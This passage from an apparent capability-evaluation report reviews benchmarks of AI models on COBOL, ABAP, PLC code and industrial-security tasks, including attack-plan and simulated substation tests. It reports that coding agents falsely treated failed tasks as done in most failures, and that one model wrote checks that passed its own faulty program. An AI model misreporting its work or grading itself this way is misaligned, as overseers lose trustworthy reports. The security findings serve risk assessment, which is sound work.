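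Every model failed 20 of the tasks in every run. Nineteen of these involve lists or arrays, often combined with logical conditions or calculations. The 16 SAP database tasks were not especially hard by comparison. Each was solved by at least one model, and GPT-5 succeeded in 68% of its runs on them, though this figure is rough because there are so few tasks.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to solve a task in nearly all of their ten runs or in almost none. Wallraven and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback repairs syntax but can't give a model understanding it lacks. They may be right, but a task that all eight models fail in every run could also have an unclear specification or a faulty unit test. If all 20 unsolved tasks were defective, GPT-5's success rate on the other 160 would be about 87%.

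Both leading models are now well out of date, since OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic has released Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to TH Köln's *Projects* (2026), practitioners published first results for newer models in February 2026, including one called ABAP-1. The January figures are therefore best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

One of the study's authors works for CONSILIO, a consultancy whose *Does AI speak ABAP?* (2026) promotes the study to companies planning SAP migrations. The risk of bias seems modest because the tasks and code are public and anyone with SAP's trial software can repeat the experiment.

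Cosine's *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages*, from March 2026, reports a second set of ABAP results. It covers about 200 tasks in ABAP, COBOL, Rust and the chip-design language Verilog. The three models tested, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Devstral, passed roughly 20–30% of the ABAP tasks. Cosine sells specialised coding agents, so it has a more direct interest in general models scoring low. The tasks also include debugging and completing existing code, so a direct comparison with GPT-5's 19% or 77% is unreliable.

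### COBOLEval and the repair loop

COBOL has had a public benchmark for longer. *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL* (Gordon-Hall, 2024) introduced COBOLEval, a set of 146 HumanEval exercises converted from Python to COBOL, with about six test cases each. It leaves out the other 18 HumanEval exercises, mostly because they use types of data that COBOL can't easily represent. GPT-4, the best general model in the comparison, had a pass@1 of 8.9%, against 67% on the Python originals, and fewer than half of its COBOL programs compiled.

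Bloop, the company behind COBOLEval, released its own COBOL models at the same time. The largest scored 10.3%, solving two more tasks than GPT-4.

Part of the difficulty came from the format of the test. COBOL requires a program to declare its working variables before it lists the values it exchanges with other programs. COBOLEval gives the model the list of exchanged values first, asks it to write the variable declarations afterwards, and then reorders the two. Gordon-Hall acknowledges that models will have seen few programs laid out this way, so the low scores may understate how much COBOL they knew.

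*COBOLAssist* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 980 compile errors from programs that three models wrote for COBOLEval into three kinds. *Incomplete code errors* are missing endings, such as an IF with no END-IF. *Syntax errors* include misplaced sections, misused functions and undeclared names. *Type-related errors* occur when a program puts one kind of data where another belongs, such as text in a numeric field.

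Mistakes in the program's overall structure were the most common, at 35% of errors, compared with 20% in an older study of human programmers. Dau and colleagues describe two errors as unique to AI models: misusing built-in functions and leaving blocks unclosed. But the human figures date from 1974, and COBOL didn't gain built-in functions or END-IF until the 1980s, so the programmers in the older study could not have made these mistakes.

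COBOLAssist is also the name of their method for repairing such errors. Suppose a program has to find the remainder when it divides a number, WS-N, by two. A model writes `WS-N MOD 2`, which resembles the notation of several other languages, but COBOL requires `FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)`. The compiler rejects the line and reports its number with a message about an unexpected word. COBOLAssist sends the program and that message back to the model, requests a corrected version and compiles it. It repeats this until the program compiles or the model has had three rounds.

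Unlike the ABAP study, this experiment had a comparison condition, in which the models tried to improve their own programs without seeing compiler messages. The results for GPT-4o were as follows.

| Condition | Programs that compile | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| First try | 41.8% | 16.4% |
| Revision without compiler messages | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| Revision with compiler messages | 95.9% | 29.5% |

Compiler messages accounted for most of the increase in programs that compiled. But about a third of the increase in correct programs came from revision alone, which suggests that revision alone also accounted for some of the improvement in the ABAP study.

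Even after repair, about 70% of the programs that compiled gave wrong answers on at least one test case. Compiler errors identify invalid COBOL, but not valid code that calculates the wrong thing. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the 70% figure is out of date, but newer models have had the same problem on larger programs.

### Training a model on COBOL

The same five researchers also tried to overcome the shortage of public code. For *COBOL-Coder*, published in April 2026, they searched GitHub, the largest public store of software, for COBOL. After removing duplicates and unsuitable files, they had 40,829 files, of which 31,492 compiled, some only after automatic repair. These contained 38.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. StarCoder2, an open coding model, was trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens of code in many languages, more than 80,000 times as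 much.

To get more training data, the researchers had GPT-4o translate Java programs into COBOL. They kept a translation if it compiled, if GPT-4o judged that it did the same job as the original, and if translating it back gave something close to the original Java. This produced about 173,000 Java-COBOL pairs. They added questions and answers based on textbooks and technical websites, then trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder on the whole collection.

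They tested the resulting model, also called COBOL-Coder, on COBOLEval and on COBOLCodeBench, a set of 46 harder tasks that resemble business software. They also built COBOL-JavaTrans, a benchmark of 143 matching COBOL and Java programs, to test translation in both directions. All figures in the table are pass@1 percentages.

| Model | COBOLEval | COBOLCodeBench | COBOL to Java | Java to COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
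| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 2.7 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| COBOL-Coder 14B | 49.3 | 4.3 | 83.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 16.4 | 0 | 85.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.1 | 2.2 | 89.5 | 3.9 |

The extra training raised the COBOLEval score from 2.7% to 49.3%. A shortage of public code is therefore a weaker barrier than it sounds, at least for short programs, because a general model can generate training data for a specialised one. Safety testers therefore can't treat a general model's poor COBOL score as an upper limit on what someone could get from an open model after further training.

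COBOL-Coder's advantage nearly disappeared on the harder tasks in COBOLCodeBench, where it solved two of 46 (4.3%) and GPT-OSS-120B solved one. But in a small survey, COBOL developers ranked COBOL-Coder first on every Java-to-COBOL task, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Only three developers took part, all from the researchers' own network, and two of the researchers work for the software company FPT.

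Small differences in COBOLEval scores also deserve little weight, because GPT-4's own results vary between sources. In Gordon-Hall's test, its pass@1 was 8.9% and 48% of its programs compiled. The corresponding figures were 9.1% and 32% in *COBOLAssist*, and 15.8% and 24% in *COBOL-Coder*. *COBOLAssist* and *COBOL-Coder* used different compiler versions, and differences in prompts or in the version of GPT-4 may also have contributed.

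### Reading COBOL

The translation results show a large gap between reading COBOL and writing it. GPT-4o turned 85% of the COBOL programs into correct Java but only 2% of the Java programs into correct COBOL. An intruder who wants to know what an existing program does needs to read code more than write it, so the low writing scores could lead people to underestimate the risk. However, the COBOL programs in this benchmark were short and tidy. AI models wrote them, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

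Two other benchmarks test how well AI systems read longer programs, and they suggest very different levels of ability. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) had five AI systems write documentation for 200 COBOL programs of 300 to 5,000 lines. Its software extracted testable statements from the documentation, such as a rule for calculating an insurance premium, and ran the original program to check them. Overall scores ranged from 86% for GPT-4o to 92% for a specialised commercial product, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 90%.

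These scores probably overstate how well the models understand the code. The check on behaviour counts only the statements a system makes, so cautious documentation can do well on it, although other parts of the score penalise omissions. Many of the programs are public demonstrations from companies such as Amazon and IBM, and the models may have seen them in training. No human experts attempted the task for comparison.

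*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about public COBOL code that calculates payments for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Several scored above 98% when they could choose from a list of answers. Without the list, accuracy fell by 30 to 60 percentage points. With about 32,000 tokens of material to read, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 98.4% to 62.3%, and with 512,000 tokens it scored 32.0%.

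A high score on multiple-choice questions about COBOL is poor evidence that a model can explain an unfamiliar program unaided. The same caution would apply to a safety evaluation that used a question set to cover mainframes.

### Larger programs and newer models

*Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) comes closer to the work of maintaining a real system. It contains hundreds of tasks in six old languages or language versions, and 46% of the tasks are in COBOL. The model works as an agent that can read files and run programs, and it has to fix a bug, add a feature or translate a program into another language. In one COBOL task, it repairs four parts of a program that calculates charges for borrowed railway wagons, then writes a fifth part. The model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests.

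The 12 combinations of model and agent solved between 16.9% and 42.5% of the tasks, although the leading models scored above 70% on two popular benchmarks of modern software work. GPT-5.3-Codex did best overall and reached 34.8% on COBOL. Claude Opus 4.6 tied with it on Java 7, at 54.2%, but scored only 18.1% on COBOL. Of the 44 tasks that no model solved, 31 were in COBOL.

Tchourakov and colleagues attribute this mainly to silent errors. A Java program that goes wrong often stops and reports where, so the agent can try again. A COBOL program with a wrongly defined number may run to the end and print a plausible result. In one payroll task, an agent deducted $275 for health insurance where the correct amount was $125. The program still passed 24 of its 29 tests. The agent had no access to the tests and treated the job as done. In 97% of all failures, agents wrongly concluded they had succeeded.

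COBOLAssist had the same limit with weaker models and smaller programs. The limit also fits the ABAP result, where models improved steadily when the server flagged wrong answers.

The benchmark comes from Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. Factory's published scores show Droid ahead of the model developer's own agent in all four direct comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Only ten tasks are public, so outsiders can't check most of the results. Tchourakov and colleagues also describe performance on COBOL bug fixing and new code as "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.3-Codex solving more than a third of the COBOL tasks.

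All the models in that comparison now have successors, and Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), updated in October, includes many of these newer models. It tests whether models can rewrite a working program in another language, using 30 programs in modern languages and 10 COBOL programs to be translated into Java. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%.

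Vals AI doesn't publish a separate COBOL score, but its figures are enough to work one out. The modern programs count for three quarters of the overall score and the COBOL programs for one quarter, so:

COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × score on modern programs

| Model | Overall | Modern programs | COBOL, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 67.5 | 68 |
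| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 | 36.9 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3 | 10.8 | 37 |

GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-5.5 on modern programs, but the two are about equal on COBOL. Of the 20 highest-ranked models, 17 have a calculated COBOL score between 68% and 70%, and none of the 79 listed models exceeds 70% by more than rounding error. This is probably because the strong models pass nearly every test for seven of the ten programs and fail the other three completely. Those three could be very hard, or their tests could be faulty. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests.

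Either way, this benchmark provides no evidence that GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.5 at modernising COBOL, although the overall scores alone would suggest it. Terminal-Bench, a general benchmark for agents, also includes a COBOL modernisation task, which GPT-5.5 solved in all five attempts.

Vals AI gives partial credit for each hidden test a program passes, so the 70% also doesn't mean that models have doubled their COBOL skill since Legacy-Bench. The payroll program with the wrong deduction, which failed in Legacy-Bench, would earn 83% under Vals AI's rule. Legacy-Bench's stricter rule is more realistic for a bank, but an attacker who only needs a rough understanding of a program might be satisfied with partly correct output.

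### What the coding benchmarks leave out

Most of the tasks are short exercises or self-contained programs, unlike the systems that matter. The Social Security Administration, for example, has 60 million lines of COBOL that depend on one another in ways no 146-task benchmark can imitate. *Enterprise Scale COBOL to Java Translation* reports that IBM tested its translation product on ten customers' applications and 20 sample programs, with a typical score above 75% for correctness. But an AI model did the grading, and IBM sells the product.

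COBOLEval, *COBOL-Coder*, LegacyCodeBench and Legacy-Bench all rely on GnuCOBOL, a free compiler that runs on ordinary computers, so they leave out most of the mainframe. Legacy-Bench only approximates the software that schedules a mainframe's jobs, processes its transactions and runs one of its main databases. LegacyCodeBench doesn't run the parts of a program that call such software, but compares the model's description of them with fixed patterns. The ABAP study was more realistic because it used SAP's own system, but this was a trial copy, which has none of the custom code or business data that a company builds up over decades.

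None of these benchmarks, as their makers describe them, tests whether a model can find a security flaw, get past an access control or avoid detection. That isn't evidence that nobody has tested models on these tasks, since a security company or a bank would have little reason to put such a test in a coding benchmark.

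## Benchmarks on industrial controller code

Most of the COBOL and ABAP tests check programs that take an input, produce an answer and stop. A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats its program for as long as the machine is on, reading the sensors and setting the outputs in each pass, which engineers call a scan. Whether the program is correct depends on what it does over many scans and how the machinery responds.

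The usual beginner's exercise is a circuit that starts and stops a motor. As a ladder diagram, it is a single rung between two vertical rails. Starting from the left rail, the rung passes through a contact that closes when someone presses the start button, then through a contact that opens when someone presses the stop button, and ends at a coil that stands for the motor. A branch around the start contact holds one more contact, which is closed whenever the motor is on. Without that branch, the motor would stop as soon as the operator let go of the start button. In Structured Text, the same rung is one line:

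`Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;`

The `Motor` on the right is the value from the previous scan. Moving the brackets gives `Motor := Start OR (Motor AND NOT Stop);`, which also compiles. While someone presses both buttons, the original stops the motor and the altered version runs it. The two otherwise behave the same, so a tester who never tried that combination would pass both.

### What makes controller code hard to test

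The international standard for PLC programming long defined five languages, three of which are drawings: ladder diagrams, function block diagrams (boxes joined by lines) and sequential function charts, which resemble flowcharts. Language models mostly write these drawings as awkward text. As *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026) explains, most commercial tools export a ladder rung as a list of numbered parts, each with the numbers of the parts it connects to. A person would struggle to read even the motor rung in this form.

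Each vendor also has its own dialect. Siemens's version of Structured Text adds data types and hundreds of functions that other vendors don't have. In *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet working alone wrote programs that compiled for 58% of 718 tasks on CODESYS, a development platform that many manufacturers share, but for only 15% of 151 tasks from a Siemens library. The Siemens programs were longer, so the dialect probably isn't the only reason for the gap.

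To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to connect their experiment to each vendor's development software. Many researchers instead use free compilers, which are easier to automate but accept only the standard language or something close to it. COBOL researchers make the same compromise when they use GnuCOBOL in place of a mainframe.

### Compiling and working

Yang and colleagues also use the name AutoPLC for the scaffold they built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold looks up similar programs and the vendor's functions, writes a program, and uses the compiler's messages to correct it up to three times. It produced compiling programs for 91% to 93% of the tasks in each of the three collections that make up the 914-task benchmark. On the Siemens library, the rate fell from 93% to 60% without the similar programs and to 66% without the corrections. Some of the similar programs may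 have been very close to the answers, because they came from the same libraries as the tasks and the researchers excluded only those with overlapping names.

A compiler checks whether a program follows the rules of the language, but not whether it does what the machine needs. Yang and colleagues therefore ran tests on 71 of the CODESYS tasks, and AutoPLC's program passed every test in 35 of them (49%). At that rate, a compile score of 93% would mean that about 46% of the programs work. AutoPLC's advantage over MapCoder, a general coding tool running on the same model, was almost entirely in writing code that compiles. MapCoder compiled only 57% of the CODESYS tasks overall, but it passed every test in 34 of the 71.

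*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked behaviour much more closely. Its benchmark, CycleBench, has 301 Structured Text tasks, each with a hidden reference program. CycleBench runs the model's program and the reference on the same inputs and compares every output after every scan. When eight models each wrote one program per task without help, 84.9% of the programs compiled and 74.6% matched the reference throughout.

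GPT-4o made one of its mistakes in a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit's value moves to the next. Its program updated the first bit before copying the old value to the second, so the new value spread through the whole row in one scan. Starting from 1111, a shift that should have given 0111 gave 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared the row, and the outputs matched the reference again. A tester who checked only the final outputs would have passed this program. Such a tester would have missed 98 of the 157 wrong programs in the sample that Chen and colleagues examined.

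The share of programs that worked fell from 87% when the reference program had at most 20 lines to 49% when it had more than 80. Half of the reference programs have 29 lines or fewer, so the overall score is a better measure of performance on small building blocks than on a plant's full program.

In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted written descriptions of ten industrial plants into 65 tasks in which new code had to fit into an existing project, with its names, connections and function blocks. Seven models, each working inside a scaffold also called SemaPLC, produced code that compiled 89% of the time on average, but they averaged only 52 out of 100 for matching the reference program's outputs. Tu and colleagues work mainly for the manufacturer Midea and its robotics subsidiary KUKA, which uses the scaffold in a product, so they have an interest in the scaffold performing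 well.

Other researchers have had less success with these scaffolds. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC around GPT-4o and ran it on CycleBench, it solved 46% of the tasks, while GPT-4o alone solved 73%. Their version of AutoPLC also did worse than the plain models, at 63% against 75%. They had to replace AutoPLC's connection to the vendor's software and cap SemaPLC's spending, which may explain much of the drop. Still, the results that a scaffold's developers get are a poor guide to how it would perform for others.

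The tests can be wrong. Tu and colleagues also used 117 single-block tasks from an earlier benchmark, Agents4PLC, and PLC engineers who reviewed them found faulty answer checks in 43. Even after repairs, the formal verification tool that graded these tasks had trouble with timers. In a separate check of 32 programs with timers, it reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties it was supposed to prove or disprove, and the grading rule counts no verdict as a failure. This is a serious limitation because waiting a set time is one of the most common things a controller does.

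Grading code without running it can err in the other direction, by scoring faulty code too highly. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compares 21 ways of wording a request on 25 industrial tasks, using DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports near-perfect scores for Structured Text. The scores came from a measure of textual similarity, other AI models and human experts, none of which would reliably catch an error like the one in the shift register.

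### Running a simulated machine

CycleBench takes its sensor readings from a script, so nothing the program does can change them. In a plant, the program's commands affect later readings. Suppose a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though every command came in the right order.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests Structured Text programs by connecting them to simulated machines. The researchers based its 100 tasks on patterns in 2,201 industrial project files and documents, and ran each program under several conditions, such as slower equipment. Easy tasks involve one function, Medium tasks link several functions in one job, and Hard tasks require separate jobs to share equipment. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both Easy and Medium cases and 24.5% of Hard ones.

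The table shows GPT-5.5's results on the three benchmarks, in percent. The SemaPLC row shows results with the scaffold, and its last figure is the average degree of agreement with the reference, not the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | What the program had to do | Compiled | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleBench | Match a reference after every scan | 96.7 | 84.4 |
| SemaPLC, project tasks | Fit into a project and match a reference | 100 | 65.4 |
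| PLCWorld, Easy | Perform one function on a simulated machine | not reported | 84.0 |
| PLCWorld, Hard | Coordinate jobs that share equipment | not reported | 24.5 |

Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately. A program could finish its task and still break a safety rule, for example by moving something that was supposed to stay locked. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the Hard motion-control cases that ran and 32% of the Hard material-handling cases.

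Adding one of four scaffolds to GPT-5.5, including versions of AutoPLC and SemaPLC, did not consistently improve its results. In one failure, a model using the Agents4PLC scaffold wrote both the program and the properties used to check it, and misread the same sensor in both. The program would not release the workpiece until a receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release. As a result, the program never finished the job, although it passed the model's checks.

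The 24.5% score is probably too low for today's best models. In the tests without scaffolds, the models wrote each program without tools or a chance to watch the machine and revise. None of these three benchmarks includes GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. The score is also weak evidence of safety, because running a process well takes more precision than disrupting it.

### Instruction List

Instruction List is a text language that resembles assembly code. The standard dropped it in its fourth edition, but Mitsubishi's FX controllers, which are common in smaller Asian factories, still run programs written in it. *Multi-Hardware Benchmarking of Open-Source Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports tests of ten open models on 285 questions about this dialect. The best, a version of Qwen3.5, passed 70.9% of them on its own and 95.8% when given three similar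 questions with their answers. With the same help, a much smaller Qwen model improved from 24.2% to 85.3%.

These figures measure whether the code's syntax is valid. No free compiler exists for the dialect, so the researchers wrote a checker that reads a program without running it. The checker would accept a program that connected the start button to the wrong input. The retrieved examples could also be nearly identical to the question, because 60 of the 285 items are traffic-light programs that differ only in their timings. The results do show that a small model on an office computer can write syntactically valid code in a nearly forgotten language if someone supplies examples.

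### Ladder diagrams and other drawings

In an early test, Zhang and de Sousa (2024), in *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs*, asked GPT-4 to draw ladder diagrams for 30 tasks using keyboard characters. It got none right, and it then failed three simpler tasks, including the motor circuit. When they asked for sequential function charts instead, GPT-4 produced correct ones for the motor and a hydraulic press, though not every time, and failed on a pair of alternating pumps.

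The format explains some of this. One missing space can break a connection in a diagram drawn with keyboard characters, and Zhang and de Sousa suspect that GPT-4 handled spaces badly. A model might therefore be able to work out the logic of a rung but not draw it.

*Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model* (2025), the same team's next study, required no drawing. The team generated random sequential charts, used fixed rules to turn each into an equivalent ladder program, and asked a model to recover the chart. GPT-4o mini recovered 14% of the charts in a mixed set when given only a few examples. After further training on 100 examples, it recovered 79%, and up to 91% in a set with fewer kinds of branch. But the "ladder" programs were lines of text of the form "if these conditions hold, set these values", and the charts had no inputs, outputs or actions. The results are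 encouraging for converting the logic, but they are little evidence of how well a model would handle the diagrams used in a plant.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2025) collected more than 14,000 pieces of ladder code from production lines. They had a PLC programmer describe each piece in words, then trained small open models to write the code from the description. The best model reproduced 67% of 500 test programs exactly. A model almost nine times as large, which was given similar examples but no extra training, reproduced at most 52%. Exact matching fails a program that does the same job with a different layout, but Kang and colleagues used it because testing ladder code properly usually requires a separate simulator. Their data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test with a newer model.

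More recent work has made progress on the format, with little evidence about behaviour:

- Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4SFC*, generated sequential charts from descriptions of real manufacturing projects at Bosch. Between 75% and 94% were valid files, which is the graphical counterpart of compiling.
- Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins (2026), in *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation*, converted a ladder program from Rockwell's format to Siemens's and got 90.6% of its 437 elements right. That leaves 41 elements partly or wholly wrong in the one program they tried. Branches, like the one that keeps the motor running, were among the weakest parts, at 85.4%.
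- *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3 from June 2026, did test whether programs worked. The models did well in Structured Text and made more errors in function block diagrams, where they had to keep many cross-references consistent. It didn't cover ladder diagrams.

Companies are nevertheless applying models to graphical programs. According to *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026), Spec2Control turns written descriptions into function block diagrams and loads them onto a controller. *LLM-Based Program Analysis for Ladder Program* (2026) describes a Mitsubishi Electric tool that explains existing ladder programs. As with COBOL, reading programs matters more to an intruder than writing them, but among these ladder studies only Zhang and de Sousa's measures how well models read, and it does so with simplified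 conversions.

Research on PLC code covers Structured Text far more than ladder diagrams. Zhang and de Sousa's 2025 paper lists ten earlier datasets, of which nine include Structured Text and one, a private collection from Kang and colleagues, has ladder diagrams. In *Recent Advances in PLC Programming Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, Mező and Jacsó (2026) classify 15 of the 24 studies they review under Structured Text and one under ladder diagrams. Yet Zhang and de Sousa quote a figure that ladder diagrams account for more than 80% of PLC programming worldwide. Outsiders can now test whether a model's Structured Text program compiles, behaves correctly and can run a simulated machine, but none of the ladder diagram studies ran the finished programs.

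## Security benchmarks for industrial systems

Writing good Structured Text doesn't show that a model could find its way around an unfamiliar substation or change anything there. A few public benchmarks and studies test this kind of skill directly. Some use exam questions about industrial security or requests for an attack plan, while others let the model act on a device. None of them is among the tests in the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

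### Exam questions

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) collects multiple-choice questions like those in professional exams for people who secure industrial plants. Two of its four question sets are about OT. One has 43 questions on general concepts, from a certificate offered by the security company Fortinet. The other has 53 questions on the terminology, structure and prescribed methods of IEC 62443, a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. The remaining two sets cover Cisco networking and Fortinet's security products.

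The researchers compared each score with 80%, a typical pass mark for such exams. Many leading models passed on OT concepts, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on IEC 62443, with 81%. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored lower. On Fortinet's products, the highest score was 62.4%. Keppler and colleagues conclude that models have learned the general ideas but not the details found in formal standards and vendors' manuals, probably because their training data contains little of either. Researchers explain poor COBOL and ABAP scores in the same way.

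The evidence on the industrial questions is thin. A score of 81% on 53 questions means 43 right answers, and 42 would have been a fail. With so few questions, chance alone could move a score by about ten percentage points either way. The set on OT concepts is even less informative, because most of it is easy. For 29 of its 43 questions, at least two of three very small models answered correctly, which leaves only 14 that could distinguish stronger models.

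On the hardest third of the IEC 62443 questions, even the largest models of known size scored below 40%, hardly better than small ones. The researchers take this as a sign that making models bigger doesn't supply specialised knowledge. They may be right, but they defined the hardest third as the questions models most often got wrong, so the low scores are partly a result of that definition.

The questions came from free websites where exam candidates share material. Models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise scores, but candidates tend to share questions they found difficult or surprising, which would lower them. The researchers reviewed every answer by hand and corrected or removed the doubtful ones, though some errors may remain.

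The subject of the questions is a bigger problem for judging danger than their number. IEC 62443 is guidance for people who build and defend industrial systems, and an intruder doesn't need most of its vocabulary. A failing score on it is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe. The newest models compared also date from 2025, and they answered from memory, whereas a model working as an agent can often look things up.

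### Attack plans on paper

Planning an attack takes more than recall, because the model has to connect facts about a particular target into a sequence of steps toward a goal. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported in October that the security company Frenos had tested this with ten models. Its researchers gave the models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective. In 2,520 of the nearly 17,000 tests, the model attempted to write a complete attack plan.

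Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts at a complete plan. Another three, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

If every model made the same number of attempts, each made 252. With that many attempts, the gap between 90% and 36% is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 36.2% and 31.9% could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that a few models are much better at this task than the rest, but it gives little reason to rank the models in the middle.

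The reason three frontier models did so badly is less clear. They may be worse at planning, and they may also have refused, since many developers train their models to decline requests for attack plans. If Frenos counted refusals as failures, a low score would partly measure a model's tendency to refuse. That would also explain how a free model could beat three frontier models. This is a guess, and outsiders can't check it because Frenos hasn't disclosed which models it tested. They also can't tell whether the three strongest models are publicly available, or repeat the test on those models' successors to see how fast scores are rising.

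Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results. The company's product announcement in *CIO Influence*, *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, describes its main business as simulated penetration testing of OT, which means using a model of a client's industrial network to look for ways into it. The study's task is close to what the company sells. This doesn't make the 90% figure wrong, but it makes the missing details more important. However, Harry Thomas, Frenos's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple scaffold and that a better one could have raised the scores.

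Even if the 90% figure were accurate, it would be a success rate for written plans. A plan can be correct in outline and still fail because a device returns something unexpected, or because the attacker can't format a message the way the device requires.

### CritBench's simulated substation

Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CritBench*, tested models on digital electrical substations, where protective relays and measuring devices exchange messages over a computer network. An international standard, IEC 61850, defines most of these messages and the files that describe the equipment. The benchmark has 81 tasks of three types:

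- **Configuration files (30 tasks).** The model reads files that describe a substation's equipment and connections, some of them from real hardware. It might have to count the protective functions in a relay, or compare two versions of a file and find equipment that somebody added without documenting it.
- **Recorded traffic (30 tasks).** The model examines recordings of messages between devices. Simple tasks ask about one device or setting. Harder ones require the model to recognise the same device in recordings from two parts of the network.
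- **A live simulated device (21 tasks).** The model connects to software that imitates a substation device. Some tasks ask only for an inventory of what is there, while others require the model to change the device's state.

For the first two types, the grading software compares the model's answer with a known one. For live tasks that involve a change, it reads the device's internal state, so a model can't pass just by reporting success. This is a sensible precaution because the coding agents in Legacy-Bench often wrongly treated tasks as finished. Some tasks also give partial credit.

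The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) and two open-weight Chinese models (Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5). They ran each with and without CritLayer, a set of tools they had written for the benchmark. CritLayer gave the model ready-made functions that handled the industrial protocols and returned organised results. Without it, the model worked almost entirely from a command line and had to work out for itself how to communicate with the device.

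Each cell in the table gives the score without CritLayer, then the score with it, in percent.

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device | All 81 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 | 82.5 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 | 69.8 → 89.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 | 67.9 → 89.6 |
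| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 | 69.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 | 36.3 → 56.5 |

Without the tools, the live tasks were the hardest type for every model except GPT-5 nano. Qwen3.5 answered 80.5% of the questions about configuration files correctly but scored only 25.5% on the live device. The models knew the standard's terminology and could describe a substation, but many couldn't operate one. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 often repeated the same actions when a tool returned unfamiliar data or failed without an error message. Silent failures also stopped the agents that worked on COBOL.

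### The effect of purpose-built tools

CritLayer raised the five models' average score by 38 percentage points on the live tasks, 15 on configuration files and 7 on recorded traffic. With it, the free model Qwen3.5 did far better on the live device than the leading model GPT-5.1 did without it, so the choice of tools mattered more on these tasks than the choice between the two models.

This suggests that the models' main difficulty was turning an intention into a correctly formatted message, more than knowing what a substation is. That barrier is weak, because one expert can write tools that everyone else can reuse. Low scores from a test that gave models only a command line would underestimate what the models could do for an attacker with better tools.

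The 98.1% figure may also overstate how well a model would do outside the benchmark. The same team wrote the tasks and the tools, so the tools may suit these tasks especially well. CritBench also narrows the model's options by giving it only the tools relevant to the type of task, and an intruder in a real substation would not have that help. When other researchers rebuilt two scaffolds for writing PLC code, the scaffolds made the models perform worse. Independent tests on new tasks are needed to show how well CritLayer's benefits carry over.

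Neither set of scores measures uplift, since no people attempted the tasks, and CritLayer would presumably have helped them too.

### Why CritBench has several overall scores

The paper reports three overall scores for GPT-5.1: 82.5%, 86.4% and 95.1%. The lowest is for runs without CritLayer and the highest for runs with it. Both are averages that weight each type by its number of tasks. For the runs without the tools:

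(30 × 95.7 + 30 × 85.0 + 21 × 60.1) ÷ 81 = 82.5

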